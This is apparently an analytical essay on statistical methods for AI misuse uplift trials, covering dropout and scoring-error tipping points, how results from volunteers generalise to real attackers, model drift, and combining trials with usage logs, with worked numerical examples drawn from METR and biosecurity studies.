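### Dropout and scoring errors together

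*Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes "two-way tipping-point analyses" in the evoke and evoke+ drug trials, which varied two missing-data assumptions at once to find the combinations of departures that would change the conclusion. Analysts of an uplift trial can do the same with dropout on one axis and scoring errors on the other.

For Active Site's main outcome, the dropout axis is the number of the model arm's 13 leavers who would have completed all three tasks had they stayed, assuming none of the internet arm's leavers would have. The scoring axis is the number of participants in either arm whose completion was scored incorrectly, assuming the errors fall where they most weaken the conclusion. The table gives the largest number of model-arm leavers who could have completed all three tasks with each conclusion still following.

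| Misjudged people | "Less than twofold", using the estimate alone | "Less than fivefold", using the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 leavers | 5 leavers |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Fails |
| 3 | 0 | Fails |
| 4 | Fails | Fails |

The twofold claim can withstand six dropouts alone or three wrongly scored participants alone, but three dropouts and two wrongly scored participants together overturn it. The fivefold claim survives sampling error, which the twofold claim does not, but two false passes in the internet arm are enough to overturn it, even if dropout caused no bias.

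For growing cells, the estimate stays positive as long as the number of people who left the internet arm but would have succeeded, plus the number of misjudged people, is no more than ten. It therefore stays positive under the worst possible dropout, but one misjudged person on top of that would reverse its sign.

Although 25 people dropped out, they would have had to be very unusual to change the main result. If the 13 who left the model arm had finished at the same rate as those who stayed, fewer than one would be expected to have completed everything. A single scoring error could change the result more than a single dropout, but scoring errors are much easier to rule out. Researchers can't find out what the leavers would have achieved, but they can check the records of the five people who were scored as completing everything without a model.

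## How different may real attackers be from trial volunteers before the finding fails?

Even a trial free of dropout, leakage and scoring errors can be wrong about attackers, because it measures the model's effect on volunteers. Researchers usually address this with a sentence of caution. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), for example, 40 people looked for weaknesses in a computer network, some with an AI model and some without. The paper warns that its findings may not hold for other participants, models or settings. That warning doesn't specify how much attackers would have to differ from the 40 participants before the finding failed.

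### One unrecorded trait

Volunteers and attackers can differ in many ways that do no damage to the conclusion. A difference causes trouble only if it changes how much the model helps. Statisticians call a trait that does so an effect modifier. Take persistence, and suppose nobody recorded it. Let d₁ be the model's effect on persistent people and d₀ its effect on everyone else. If a share p of volunteers and a share q of attackers are persistent, then

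effect among volunteers = p·d₁ + (1 − p)·d₀

effect among attackers = q·d₁ + (1 − q)·d₀

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

bias = (d₁ − d₀) × (q − p)

The bias is the difference in effect between people with and without the trait, times the difference in how common the trait is between real attackers and trial volunteers.

In another invented trial, the model adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, and the developer concludes that it would add less than 10 points among attackers. Persistent people make up 10% of the volunteers and 60% of the attackers, so q − p is 0.5. The effect among attackers is 5 + 0.5 × (d₁ − d₀), which reaches 10 once persistent people gain 10 points more than others. These success rates would do it:

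| Group | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent people | 8% | 22% | 14 points | 2.75 |
| Everyone else | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| Volunteers (10% persistent) | 2.6% | 7.6% | 5 points | 2.9 |
| Attackers (60% persistent) | 5.6% | 15.6% | 10 points | 2.8 |

Researchers could easily miss this in the trial. Of 200 volunteers, only about 20 would be persistent. Even if the researchers knew which 20, the 95% interval for the effect on them would extend about 30 points either side of the estimate.

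Persistent people succeed more often with or without the model, but the model multiplies both groups' chances of success by almost the same factor. Attackers who would overturn the finding that the model adds less than 10 points to the success rate would not overturn the finding that it raises the rate less than threefold. Whether a trait modifies the effect therefore depends on whether we measure the effect as a difference or a ratio.

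### The frontier for this example

"Less than 10 points" holds as long as (d₁ − d₀) × (q − p) is below 5 points. With 10% of volunteers persistent, the frontier runs through these combinations:

| Share of attackers who are persistent | Difference from volunteers | Extra uplift for persistent people at which the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 50 points |
| 35% | 25 | 20 |
| 60% | 50 | 10 |
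| 85% | 75 | 6.7 |
| 100% | 90 | 5.6 |

This curve never reaches either axis. There is no bias if persistence makes no difference to uplift, however persistent attackers are, or if persistence is equally common among attackers and volunteers, however much it affects uplift. A researcher who relaxed one assumption while holding the other at zero would therefore find no breakdown point, and might conclude that the finding was safe. However, the last row shows that if persistent people gain less than 5.6 points more than others, no mix of attackers can overturn the claim.

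These calculations use the 5-point estimate and ignore sampling error. With about 230 people in each arm, the upper end of the 95% interval would be near 9 points, which leaves one point for bias instead of five. The claim would then fail once persistent people gained 2 points more than others.

The same arithmetic applies to the Active Site trial. The upper end of the interval around its main result is about 7 points, which leaves the claim of "less than 10 points" a margin of 3 points. If a trait were as unevenly spread as persistence is here, the claim would fail once people with the trait gained about 6 points more than people without it. Using only the estimate of −1.4 points, that difference would have to be about 23 points.

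A finding that the model helps is harder to overturn this way, because the average effect among attackers cannot be negative unless the model makes some kind of person less likely to succeed. A claim that uplift is small can fail even if the model helps everybody, because attackers may include more of the people it helps most. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, the lower limit of the interval corresponds to a gain of about 7 percentage points. If a trait were 50 percentage points more common among attackers than among volunteers, people with the trait would need to gain 14 points less than others to bring the attackers' average to zero. If 10% of the novices in the trial had the trait, the model would have to lower the accuracy of those novices by more than 5 points.

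### How attackers may differ

Persistence is only one trait on which real attackers may differ from trial volunteers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. Zhang proposes that they describe an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Researchers would specify these before the evaluation, much as they register an analysis plan.

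The direction of the bias isn't obvious. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the people researchers can recruit may be more capable than many attackers. For instance, an AI company's employees may have more technical skill, and people with security clearances may know more about the subject. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most uplift trials to use college students, who are probably already motivated and familiar with AI. If volunteers are better than attackers at using a model, a trial could overstate uplift.

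Small differences can also add up. Suppose each of the six attributes is 30 points more common among attackers than among volunteers, and each adds 3 points to the effect of the model. Alone, each difference biases the estimate by 0.9 points, too little to overturn the finding that the effect is less than 10 points. If the effects add, the total bias is 5.4 points, which is enough to overturn it.

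The formula needs d₁, and a trial provides no information about d₁ if no participant had the trait. Active Site's participants worked alone, so the trial cannot show how much a model would help a team. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, predicts that this difference will be important because lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on what they learn. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, though a modest gain could have more serious consequences. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user, which a few trials can do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, enough for at least a rough estimate for each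 group.

### Methods for bounding the bias

Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) studied the case where researchers have recorded a modifier in the trial but not in the target population. Researchers can then estimate d₁ − d₀ from the trial and have to guess only the trait's frequency in the target population. This suits misuse trials well, because researchers can give a persistence test to every volunteer but not to attackers.

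Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021) limit how much anything unrecorded can change a person's odds of being in the trial instead of the target population, without naming a trait. A computer then searches for the reweighting of the volunteers that shifts the effect most, while respecting that limit and matching the target population on recorded traits. Because the method is so general, its bounds are wide. In the invented trial, persistent people are six times as common among attackers as among volunteers, so the limit would have to be at least six. Without recorded traits to match on, a sixfold limit allows an effect among attackers of up to 45 points, because the worst-case trait is "would succeed only with the model". The formula gave 10 because it also limited how strongly the trait could affect uplift.

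In *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026) return to the product of two differences and combine it with adjustment for recorded traits. They first reweight or model the trial's results so that its recorded traits, X, match those of the target population. They then suppose that one unrecorded trait, U, accounts for everything the adjustment misses, and that the effect changes in a straight line with U. This gives

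target effect = adjusted trial effect + average of β(X)·Δ(X)

where β(X) is the change in the effect for each extra unit of U, and Δ(X) is how much higher the average of U is in the target population, both among people with the same recorded traits. If β is never larger than Γ in either direction, and Δ never larger than Λ, the target effect lies within Γ × Λ of the adjusted one. (This Γ has nothing to do with Rosenbaum's.) For the invented trial, Γ is 10 points and Λ is 0.5, so the range is 5 ± 5, or 0 to 10 points.

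Γ and Λ depend on the units of U, which is awkward for something like persistence that has no natural scale. Asiaee and colleagues therefore offer a second version based on shares of variation:

|bias| ≤ σ × √( R²₁ × R²₂ / [Var(S) × (1 − R²₃)] )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the effect across people, R²₁ is the share of the variation in the effect that U explains, and R²₂ is the share of the variation in trial membership that U explains, all after adjusting for the recorded traits. Var(S) is the variance of the 0-or-1 label for trial membership, and R²₃ is the share of that variance that the recorded traits explain. This version also requires β and Δ to be the same at every value of X.

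Rearranging the formula gives a "robustness value", the smallest product R²₁ × R²₂ that could produce a bias of size B:

Var(S) × (1 − R²₃) × (B/σ)²

Suppose the data contain equal numbers of volunteers and attackers, with no recorded traits, so Var(S) is 0.25. If σ is 30 points, a bias of 5 points requires a product of at least 0.25 × (5/30)², or about 0.007. A trait that explained a little over 8% of the variation in who is an attacker and the same share of the variation in effects would be enough. So would persistence in the invented example above, which explains 27% of the variation in who is an attacker but only 2.5% of the variation in effects.

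This second version is hard to use for misuse trials. It needs at least the recorded traits of a sample from the target population, and nobody has such a sample of would-be attackers. Nobody can measure σ either, because it depends on both potential outcomes of the same person; the method's recommended workaround is to vary σ or use an upper limit. The robustness value also changes with the ratio of attackers to volunteers in the data. With nine attackers for every volunteer and σ still at 30 points, it would fall from 0.007 to 0.0025, though neither group had changed. The plain Γ × Λ version avoids these problems. A researcher can apply it directly to a trial's unadjusted result and treat every difference between volunteers and attackers as part of U.

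Asiaee and colleagues simulated trials of 2,000 people and target populations of 5,000. A hidden trait raised the effect by 0.5 per unit, and its average was 0.25 units higher in the target population, so the true effect there was 1.125, while the adjusted trial effect was 1. The bounds never contained the true effect when Γ, the assumed limit on the trait's influence, was below 0.5. Adding an ordinary confidence interval raised coverage to 100% even with Γ at zero, but that can only be because sampling error was large enough to span the bias of 0.125. A much larger trial would lose that protection.

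In another simulation, the baseline outcome was nonlinear and the hidden trait's influence varied with a recorded trait. Coverage stayed below 95% even with Γ set to 1. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of the bounds as conservative when the model is wrong. The bounds also did not correct errors in the adjustment for recorded traits.

An interval based on a single guess at Γ is therefore almost useless if the guess is too low. Drawing the whole frontier avoids choosing Γ in advance and lets readers with different views of attackers use the same figure. Someone still has to decide which combinations are plausible, perhaps by comparing them with traits that the trial did record.

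### Programmers who would not work without AI

Selection of this kind has already spoiled one trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's studies of experienced open-source programmers. The programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second study, which started that August, covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

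By then AI coding tools had become popular, and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

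METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. The bias formula, applied to tasks instead of people, shows how far the estimate could fall below the true value. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on tasks that programmers submit and 50% on those they withhold, and that withheld tasks make up a fifth of their work. The average saving is then about 13%, more than three times the 4% that the trial would measure.

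That "lower bound" is a judgement, unlike the bounds above. It assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most, but METR's first study found that their estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. Time records were also doubtful for people who ran several AI agents at once. Still, the reports of withheld tasks are direct evidence that people decide whether to take part, and which tasks to submit, according to the uplift they expect. Randomly assigning the remaining tasks cannot correct for this selection.

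Organisers of a misuse trial choose the tasks, so participants cannot withhold any, but people can still decline to join. Someone who uses AI for everything may not accept an even chance of spending eight weeks without it, and may be among those who would get the most from a model. A real attacker who relies on AI every day can use it without taking that chance. According to METR's post about the Active Site trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model, although pictures might have helped with troubleshooting.

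Analysts can also allow for unknown differences between populations by borrowing an estimate of how much effects vary from one trial to the next. A reanalysis of METR's first study, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that average effects vary as much between AI trials as between medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, results from repeated trials could range from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to tasks taking 193% more. This method doesn't require knowing which trait matters, but it depends on AI trials varying about as much as trials of drugs and economic policies, which one study can't establish.

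### Giving everyone a model

METR considered several new designs, including shorter experiments, better-paid ones, and assigning each programmer to one condition for the whole study. The last would stop programmers from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment, but would deter even more of those who dislike working without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a different design. Participants all had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

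This design removes both kinds of selection that affected the earlier study, since participants can't pick their tasks and nobody has to give up AI. But the pilot measures the uplift of one model over another, so it can't show whether either is much better than no model. It also covers only one task. The comparison with no model still matters to a developer who wants to know whether AI makes an attack possible at all, but one deciding whether to release a successor to a model already in public use may care more about the difference between the two models.

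### From an old model to a new one

That step adds another axis to the frontier. Wu, Luo and Geng (2023), in *On the Comparative Analysis of Average Treatment Effects Estimation via Data Combination*, distinguish two ways in which a trial and a target population can differ. In "covariate shift", the mix of recorded traits differs, and reweighting can correct for it. In "posterior drift", people with the same recorded traits have different outcomes. The paper represents drift with a function for each arm that converts the average outcome in the trial into the average outcome in the target population. Researchers can calculate the target effect if they know both functions, but they cannot learn them from a trial alone.

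A newer model is a clear case of drift. The volunteers' results with the old model stay the same however a researcher reweights them, because no volunteer used the new one. If the alternative is still the same internet, only the function for the model arm changes. (The internet may change too. McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines increasingly include AI, which would alter the control arm.)

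In the simplest version, the newer model adds g points to everyone's success rate compared with the old one. For the invented trial,

effect among attackers = 5 + 0.5 × (d₁ − d₀) + g

and the frontier for "less than 10 points" shrinks as g grows:

| Points added by the newer model (g) | Extra uplift for persistent people at which the claim fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points |
| 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 |

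At 5 points, the claim fails even if attackers are exactly like the volunteers. In the Active Site trial, a smaller increase would make it fail. The trial's interval ends at about 7 points, so a model that added 3 more would be enough. That is equivalent to two or three more people in an arm of 77 completing all the central tasks. Differences between models can be much larger. In Anthropic's weapon-planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than people with Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time. Those scores are for written plans, but models from 2026 avoid some of the errors that held Active Site's participants back, so 3 points seems a small margin.

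A new model can also change d₁ − d₀. If it does more of the work by itself, persistence may matter less, and attackers and volunteers may gain by similar amounts. But it could also help people more if they know how to direct it. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that changing only the interface could raise or lower uplift.

Drift mostly increases uplift, so it threatens a finding that uplift is small more than a finding of uplift. If newer models help at least as much as older ones, g is zero or positive, and a finding of uplift still holds unless developers add safeguards that attackers cannot bypass. A finding that uplift is small loses support with each release. Hong and colleagues tie their result to models from mid-2025 and call for new trials as models and users improve.

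It is hard to run new trials fast enough to keep up with new models. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, says a randomised trial can take two years or more from planning to final results, by which time the model may no longer be available. METR's pilot suggests a quicker way to learn about g, which is to randomise people between the old model and the new one, provided the old one still exists. Adding that result to an earlier trial's estimate would give the new model's uplift over no model, but only if the two studies used the same task and similar people. In its post on the Active Site trial, METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, or one trial that keeps recruiting as new models come out. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but most of the costs of such trials are fixed, so letting the same participants use another model adds little to the total. Comparing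 models with each other would cost more, because each extra arm needs its own participants, and the trial's 153 participants were already too few for two arms.

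## What do usage logs add, and why might both assumptions fail together?

Developers' usage logs already contain far more evidence about how people use their models than any trial could collect, but they lack most of what is needed to estimate uplift. The logs record every user's prompts and the replies from the model version in use at the time. Users bring their own projects instead of working on tasks set by a researcher, and a few may be real attackers, whom no trial can recruit.

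- They rarely contain outcomes. If someone asks how to grow a virus and never returns, that person may have succeeded, given up or never meant to try.
- They contain only users. Nobody in them went without the model, so they provide no estimate of Y(0).
- They stop at the edge of the service. The same person may be watching videos, asking a colleague or using a rival's model.
- They are a poor guide to identity and intent. One person can hold several accounts, and a student and an attacker can ask the same question in the same words.

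No published misuse study appears to have formally combined an uplift trial with usage logs, so data fusion is only a proposal in this field. The nearest examples come from software, where the finished code is at least a partial record of the outcome.

### Time savings estimated from transcripts

METR (2026) explored whether transcripts could substitute for a trial, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated, from a condensed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same successful work without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed a message. The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

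METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift, mostly because the logs have gaps. There was no control group, so a model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. Compared with 34 human estimates, the model's were within a factor of two or three on average, and usually too long. Success is also partly a guess, because the model was told to count a task as done if the user moved on without complaint. People also used Claude Code when they expected it to help, sometimes for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight code changes. Someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding, but no faster during four hours of meetings, is only 2.5 times as productive over the day.

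Epoch AI is similarly cautious about its own estimates of engineering time, which are based on Codex pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). It calls the estimates suggestive of uplift but not causal evidence, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

Estimating misuse uplift this way would be even harder. A programmer's transcript often includes the user's reaction to the code, but a conversation about growing a virus ends before anyone knows whether the virus grew. No one has 34 reliable figures for how long novices take to make a pathogen unaided, either. Even for software, METR leaves checking its estimates against a randomised trial to future work.

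### Heavy and light users inside a trial

The Active Site team recorded the chats of everyone in the model arm, so the trial had both logs and outcomes. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues used both to test whether people who exchanged more text with the models were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with heavier users doing better, worse or the same.

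Even a precise estimate of 1.39 would not show that using a model more helps. The trial randomised access, but participants chose how much to type. A keen participant may type more and also take more care at the bench, which would make heavy use look helpful. Someone whose cells keep dying may also type more, which would make heavy use look harmful. The comparison is therefore observational, even though it takes place inside a randomised trial, and interpreting it causally requires assuming no unmeasured confounding.

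Active Site could have adjusted for some of these differences because its participants took a test of nonverbal reasoning. In the internet arm, participants with better scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.11 to 3.44). A developer can't make this adjustment from its usage logs, which don't include such scores.

### Two routes to one answer

Suppose a developer filled the gaps by following up a sample of users and comparable non-users to find out who succeeded. Researchers could then combine these records with a trial. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2020) describes three purposes for doing this: to extend the trial's result to a wider population, to make the records more credible, or to estimate effects more precisely. The researchers' conclusions would depend on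 which assumption they were willing to make.

If exchangeability across studies holds, the trial gives the right effect for each set of recorded traits, and any gap between the two sources is confounding:

confounding at X = effect in the records at X − effect in the trial at X

*Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (Armendariz and Huber, 2026) describes a 2018 method by Kallus, Puli and Shalit that first learns from the records how the effect varies with traits, then learns a simple correction from the trial. The researcher subtracts this correction from the estimate based on the records. This is most useful for people the trial barely covered. For example, if the records overstate the effect by 4 points at age 20 and 5 points at age 30, a straight line gives a correction of 6 points at age 40. The researcher cannot tell from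 the data whether the line continues beyond the ages in the trial.

Without that extra step, the records add less than their size suggests. Wu and colleagues prove that under exchangeability alone, records of treatment and outcome in the target population do not improve the best achievable precision for estimating the average effect in that population. Only data on people's traits help, by showing what mix of people the trial's results should represent. A million logged conversations would then be useful mainly for their information about users' traits, which logs record poorly.

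If instead there is no unmeasured confounding, comparing users with non-users who share the same traits is enough, whoever joined the trial.

Either assumption is sufficient, given the other conditions described earlier, such as data on every relevant combination of traits. Relying on the first also requires a trial without serious dropout or leakage. Needing only one of the two assumptions offers little protection if the same fact about people makes both fail.

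### How one hidden trait breaks both assumptions

Persistence could be such a fact. In this diagram, an arrow means "affects".

```
                  U: persistence (unrecorded)
                 /            |            \
                v             v             v
   S: joins the trial   T: uses the model → Y: succeeds
```

Persistence affects both who joins the trial and who succeeds, so volunteers and attackers with the same recorded traits have different potential outcomes, and exchangeability fails. Persistence also affects who uses the model, so users and non-users differ in the same way, and the assumption of no unmeasured confounding fails too. Random assignment within the trial removes the arrow from persistence (U) to model use (T), but not the arrow from U to trial participation (S).

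The earlier invented example shows how large the errors can be. Persistent people succeed 8% of the time without the model and 22% with it, while everyone else succeeds 2% of the time without it and 6% with it. As before, 60% of attackers are persistent, but suppose recruitment has improved so that 30% of volunteers now are, and the follow-up records cover people just like the attackers. In one version, 70% of persistent people and 40% of the others choose to use the model. In the other version, 40% of persistent people and 70% of the others do, perhaps because persistent attackers worry that the developer is watching.

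| | Trial | Records, if persistent people favour the model | Records, if persistent people avoid it | Truth among attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the model | 10.8% | 17.6% | 13.4% | 15.6% |
| Success without it | 3.8% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| Difference | 7 points | 13 points | 7 points | 10 points |

When persistent people favour the model, the trial estimate is 3 points too low and the estimate from the records is 3 points too high. The true value is halfway between them only because of the numbers chosen, so averaging the two would not work in general. When persistent people avoid the model, both sources give the same wrong estimate of 7 points, and a developer could easily take that agreement as confirmation.

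METR (2026) encountered this problem in its second trial of programmers. Some programmers did not join because they expected so much from AI, and they presumably also used it more than others did. Among those who did join, the same attitude made some less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The trial's estimates of 4% and 18% less time amount to speed-ups of about 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, well below the 1.5-fold to 13-fold in METR's transcripts. Selection is only part of the explanation, because the people and tasks were also different, but the gap is in the direction expected from the diagram when the people who gain most avoid trials and favour AI.

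### What a mismatch can reveal

If both assumptions hold, people with the same recorded traits should do equally well in the trial and in the records, with the model and without it. Parikh, Morucci and colleagues (2023), in *A Double Machine Learning Approach for Combining Experimental and Observational Studies*, turn this into a statistical test. For each arm t, they estimate

θ(t) = average over X of [ E(Y | X, T = t, S = 0) − E(Y | X, T = t, S = 1) ]

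which is the success rate in the records minus the rate in the trial. If θ is clearly different from zero in either arm, at least one assumption is false.

The test can't identify which assumption fails. In the invented example where the records give 13 points, the true effect among attackers would be 7 points if exchangeability held and 13 if there were no unmeasured confounding, and the data would look the same in both cases. In this example neither assumption holds, and the true effect is 10 points. Parikh and colleagues prove the general result that no estimator is right in every case where at least one of the two assumptions holds, so a researcher has to know which one does.

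How a researcher interprets a mismatch depends on what they already believe. Parikh and colleagues reanalyse a study of small school classes that had both randomised and observational data. They estimate that small classes raised test scores by about 6 points and that a hidden confounder may have biased the observational comparison by 16 points. The 16-point figure measures confounding only if the trial's result also holds for pupils outside the trial.

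Sometimes the data do narrow the possibilities. If 60% of a population used the model and 20% of those users succeeded, at least 12% of the population would succeed with it. A trial in which 8% succeeded with the model could not then represent that population, whatever the confounding. (This ignores sampling error.)

Records can also help when either everyone or no one in them had the treatment. For the job-training programme discussed earlier, Parikh and colleagues compare the trial with survey respondents who had not taken part in the programme, and conclude that the trial's result does not generalise. Wu and colleagues point out that confounding cannot arise in records where nobody had the treatment. The same is true of usage logs, because everybody in them had the model. If a developer learned how often a representative sample of users succeeded, a difference between their success rate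 and that of the trial's model arm would be evidence of a failure of exchangeability, not confounding. The comparison would still not show how those users would have done without the model, and attackers are unlikely to answer a follow-up survey honestly.

Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies*, argue for comparing the effects in the two sources instead of the success rates in each arm. People in the records may be better or worse at the task for unrecorded reasons that don't change how much the treatment helps, so comparing success rates could lead researchers to reject useful records. Nonverbal reasoning may be such a trait. In the Active Site trial, it predicted success without models, but Hong and colleagues found no sign that it changed the models' effect (P = 0.90).

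In the invented example, comparing effects misses the problem when persistent people avoid the model, because both sources give an effect of 7 points. Comparing each arm separately would reveal gaps of nearly 3 points if the samples were large enough, so researchers could report both comparisons. Hussain and colleagues also warn that average effects can match while subgroup effects differ, and their test identifies the kinds of people for whom the two sources disagree most.

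Finding no mismatch is weak evidence when the trial is small. In Active Site's model arm, 4 of 77 people completed the three central tasks. The 95% interval for that rate is about 1% to 13%, so records with a success rate anywhere in that range would pass the test. A mismatch can also come from a fault in the trial, such as dropout or leakage, and the test cannot distinguish this from the other explanations.

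Armendariz and Huber suggest working in stages. Researchers first compare several randomised trials, which rule out confounding. If the effects differ among people with the same recorded traits, some unrecorded trait must be changing them. If the effects agree, the researchers then compare the trials with the observational data, and confounding becomes the likelier explanation for any mismatch. Armendariz and Huber apply the first stage to a trial of aspirin after stroke, treating each country as a separate experiment.

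But trials can agree simply because they all recruited the same kind of person. Armendariz and Huber consider this less plausible when the sites differ substantially. Uplift trials differ in place and task, but they all recruit people willing to join a trial, so agreement among them would be little evidence about people who are not. The existing trials also measure such different tasks that nobody could yet run the first stage.

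### When one departure determines the other

The two sources constrain each other, so a researcher who assumes how far one assumption fails can work out how far the other must fail. Xu, Nabi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inferring Comprehensive Cohort Causal Effects in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, using a study of older patients with chronic knee pain. Doctors advised 273 patients to use an anti-inflammatory drug either on the skin or by mouth, chosen at random. Another 290 declined randomisation and chose for themselves, and the researchers followed both groups in the same way. After a year, about four-fifths of the patients had a pain score, from 0 to 100. Xu and colleagues assume that the rest had pain similar to that of patients in the same group, on the same drug and with the same recorded traits.

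Xu and colleagues use one parameter for each assumption. γ measures how strongly people's choice of drug depended on the pain they would have had with it, beyond what their recorded traits explain, and γ = 0 means no unmeasured confounding. γ′ measures how strongly that pain affected whether they declined randomisation, and γ′ = 0 means exchangeability. Each drug has its own pair. Raising either parameter raises the estimated average pain if everyone had used that drug, so for each value of γ, one value of γ′ gives the same average.

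In the knee-pain data, exchangeability corresponds to γ = −1.5 for the skin treatment and −2.2 for the oral one. At γ = −1.5, if the pain a person would have with the skin treatment rises from 35 to 85, the odds that the person chose the oral drug fall by nearly two-thirds. Accepting exchangeability therefore means accepting substantial confounding of a strange kind, in which the people who chose each drug suffered more on it than the others would have.

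A simpler explanation is that nothing unrecorded influenced the choice of drug, and the people who declined randomisation had more pain than similar people in the trial, whichever drug they used. (The paper states the opposite direction, but its formulas imply this one.) The data fit both explanations equally well, and only a judgement about how patients choose favours the simpler one. The estimated effects alone would not have revealed a problem, since the difference between the drugs was −0.13 points in the trial and, assuming no confounding, −0.02 among those who chose.

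Xu and colleagues also test whether confounding could overturn the conclusion that the two drugs are equivalent within a margin of 10 points. For the whole group, the conclusion holds for every combination of γ values between −2 and 2. That range is too narrow, because it excludes the −2.2 that exchangeability, a common assumption, would require. The conclusion probably holds at −2.2 too, because the trial's own estimate is close to zero.

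When a breakdown frontier has both assumptions as axes, the link between their parameters can rule out some combinations. If the two sources disagree by more than sampling error can explain, the assumptions cannot both hold exactly, and some combinations of small violations may be impossible too. Lanners and colleagues derive bounds for the case where both assumptions fail.

An uplift trial could copy the design of the knee-pain study. People who refused to risk eight weeks without AI could choose their own tools, then do the same tasks in the same laboratory, with the same scorers, as the randomized participants. Researchers would then have outcomes and recorded traits for some of the kind of people METR's trial lost, including some who didn't use AI. The design would still miss people who avoid laboratories and researchers, as most attackers presumably would.

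## How are bounds computed when both assumptions fail?

When a trial's volunteers differ from other people and the records are confounded, the two sources together give only a range for the average effect. Lanners and colleagues calculate this range by letting each assumption fail by a stated amount. They then plot the result as a breakdown frontier, with the size of one assumption's violation on each axis.

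No developer is known to have the records of users and non-users that the method needs to study misuse, so the numbers in the main example below are invented.

### Two ranges for one missing number

We write a for the arm, with a = 1 for the model and a = 0 for the alternative. For each arm, we want the success rate if everyone, in both the trial and the records, had been in arm a. Random assignment gives us this rate for the trial group. In the records, we see how the people who chose a did, but not how the rest would have done with it. So each arm has one unknown, u(a), which is the success rate if everyone in the records had been in arm a.

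The method uses four quantities that the data do supply, each among people with the same recorded traits:

- r(a), the success rate in arm a of the trial
- e(a), the share of people in the records who chose a
- m(a), the success rate of the people who chose a
- g, the share of all the people who were in the trial

The parameter ρ limits confounding. It compares people in the records who did not choose a with those who did, supposing that both groups had been in arm a:

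|1 − E[Y(a) | X, S = 0, did not choose a] / E[Y(a) | X, S = 0, chose a]| ≤ ρ

If 66% of the model's users succeed and ρ is 0.1, the non-users would have succeeded between 59.4% and 72.6% of the time with the model. (The 0.1 is a tenth of 66%, not 10 percentage points.) Since only the people who did not choose a are uncertain, the records give a first range for the missing number:

m(a) × [1 − (1 − e(a))ρ] ≤ u(a) ≤ m(a) × [1 + (1 − e(a))ρ]

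The parameter γ limits the failure of exchangeability by comparing everyone in the records with the volunteers:

|1 − E[Y(a) | X, S = 0] / E[Y(a) | X, S = 1]| ≤ γ

(It has nothing to do with the γ in the knee-pain study.) The trial then gives another range for the same number:

r(a) × (1 − γ) ≤ u(a) ≤ r(a) × (1 + γ)

If both limits are right, u(a) has to lie in both ranges, so the researcher keeps only the overlap. It runs from the larger of the two lower ends to the smaller of the two upper ends. A weighted sum then brings the trial group back in:

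success rate if everyone were in arm a = g × r(a) + (1 − g) × u(a)

The lowest possible effect is the lowest rate with the model minus the highest rate without it, and the highest possible effect is the highest rate with the model minus the lowest rate without it. When people differ in recorded traits, the researcher computes the overlap separately for each set of traits and then averages the results.

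### A worked example

Suppose the trial group is 10% of the whole. Everyone has the same recorded traits, and γ and ρ are both 0.1.

| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the trial | 60% | 50% |
| Share of people in the records who chose it | 70% | 30% |
| Their success rate | 66% | 45% |
| Range from the records | 64.0% to 68.0% | 41.9% to 48.2% |
| Range from the trial | 54% to 66% | 45% to 55% |
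| Overlap | 64.0% to 66% | 45% to 48.2% |

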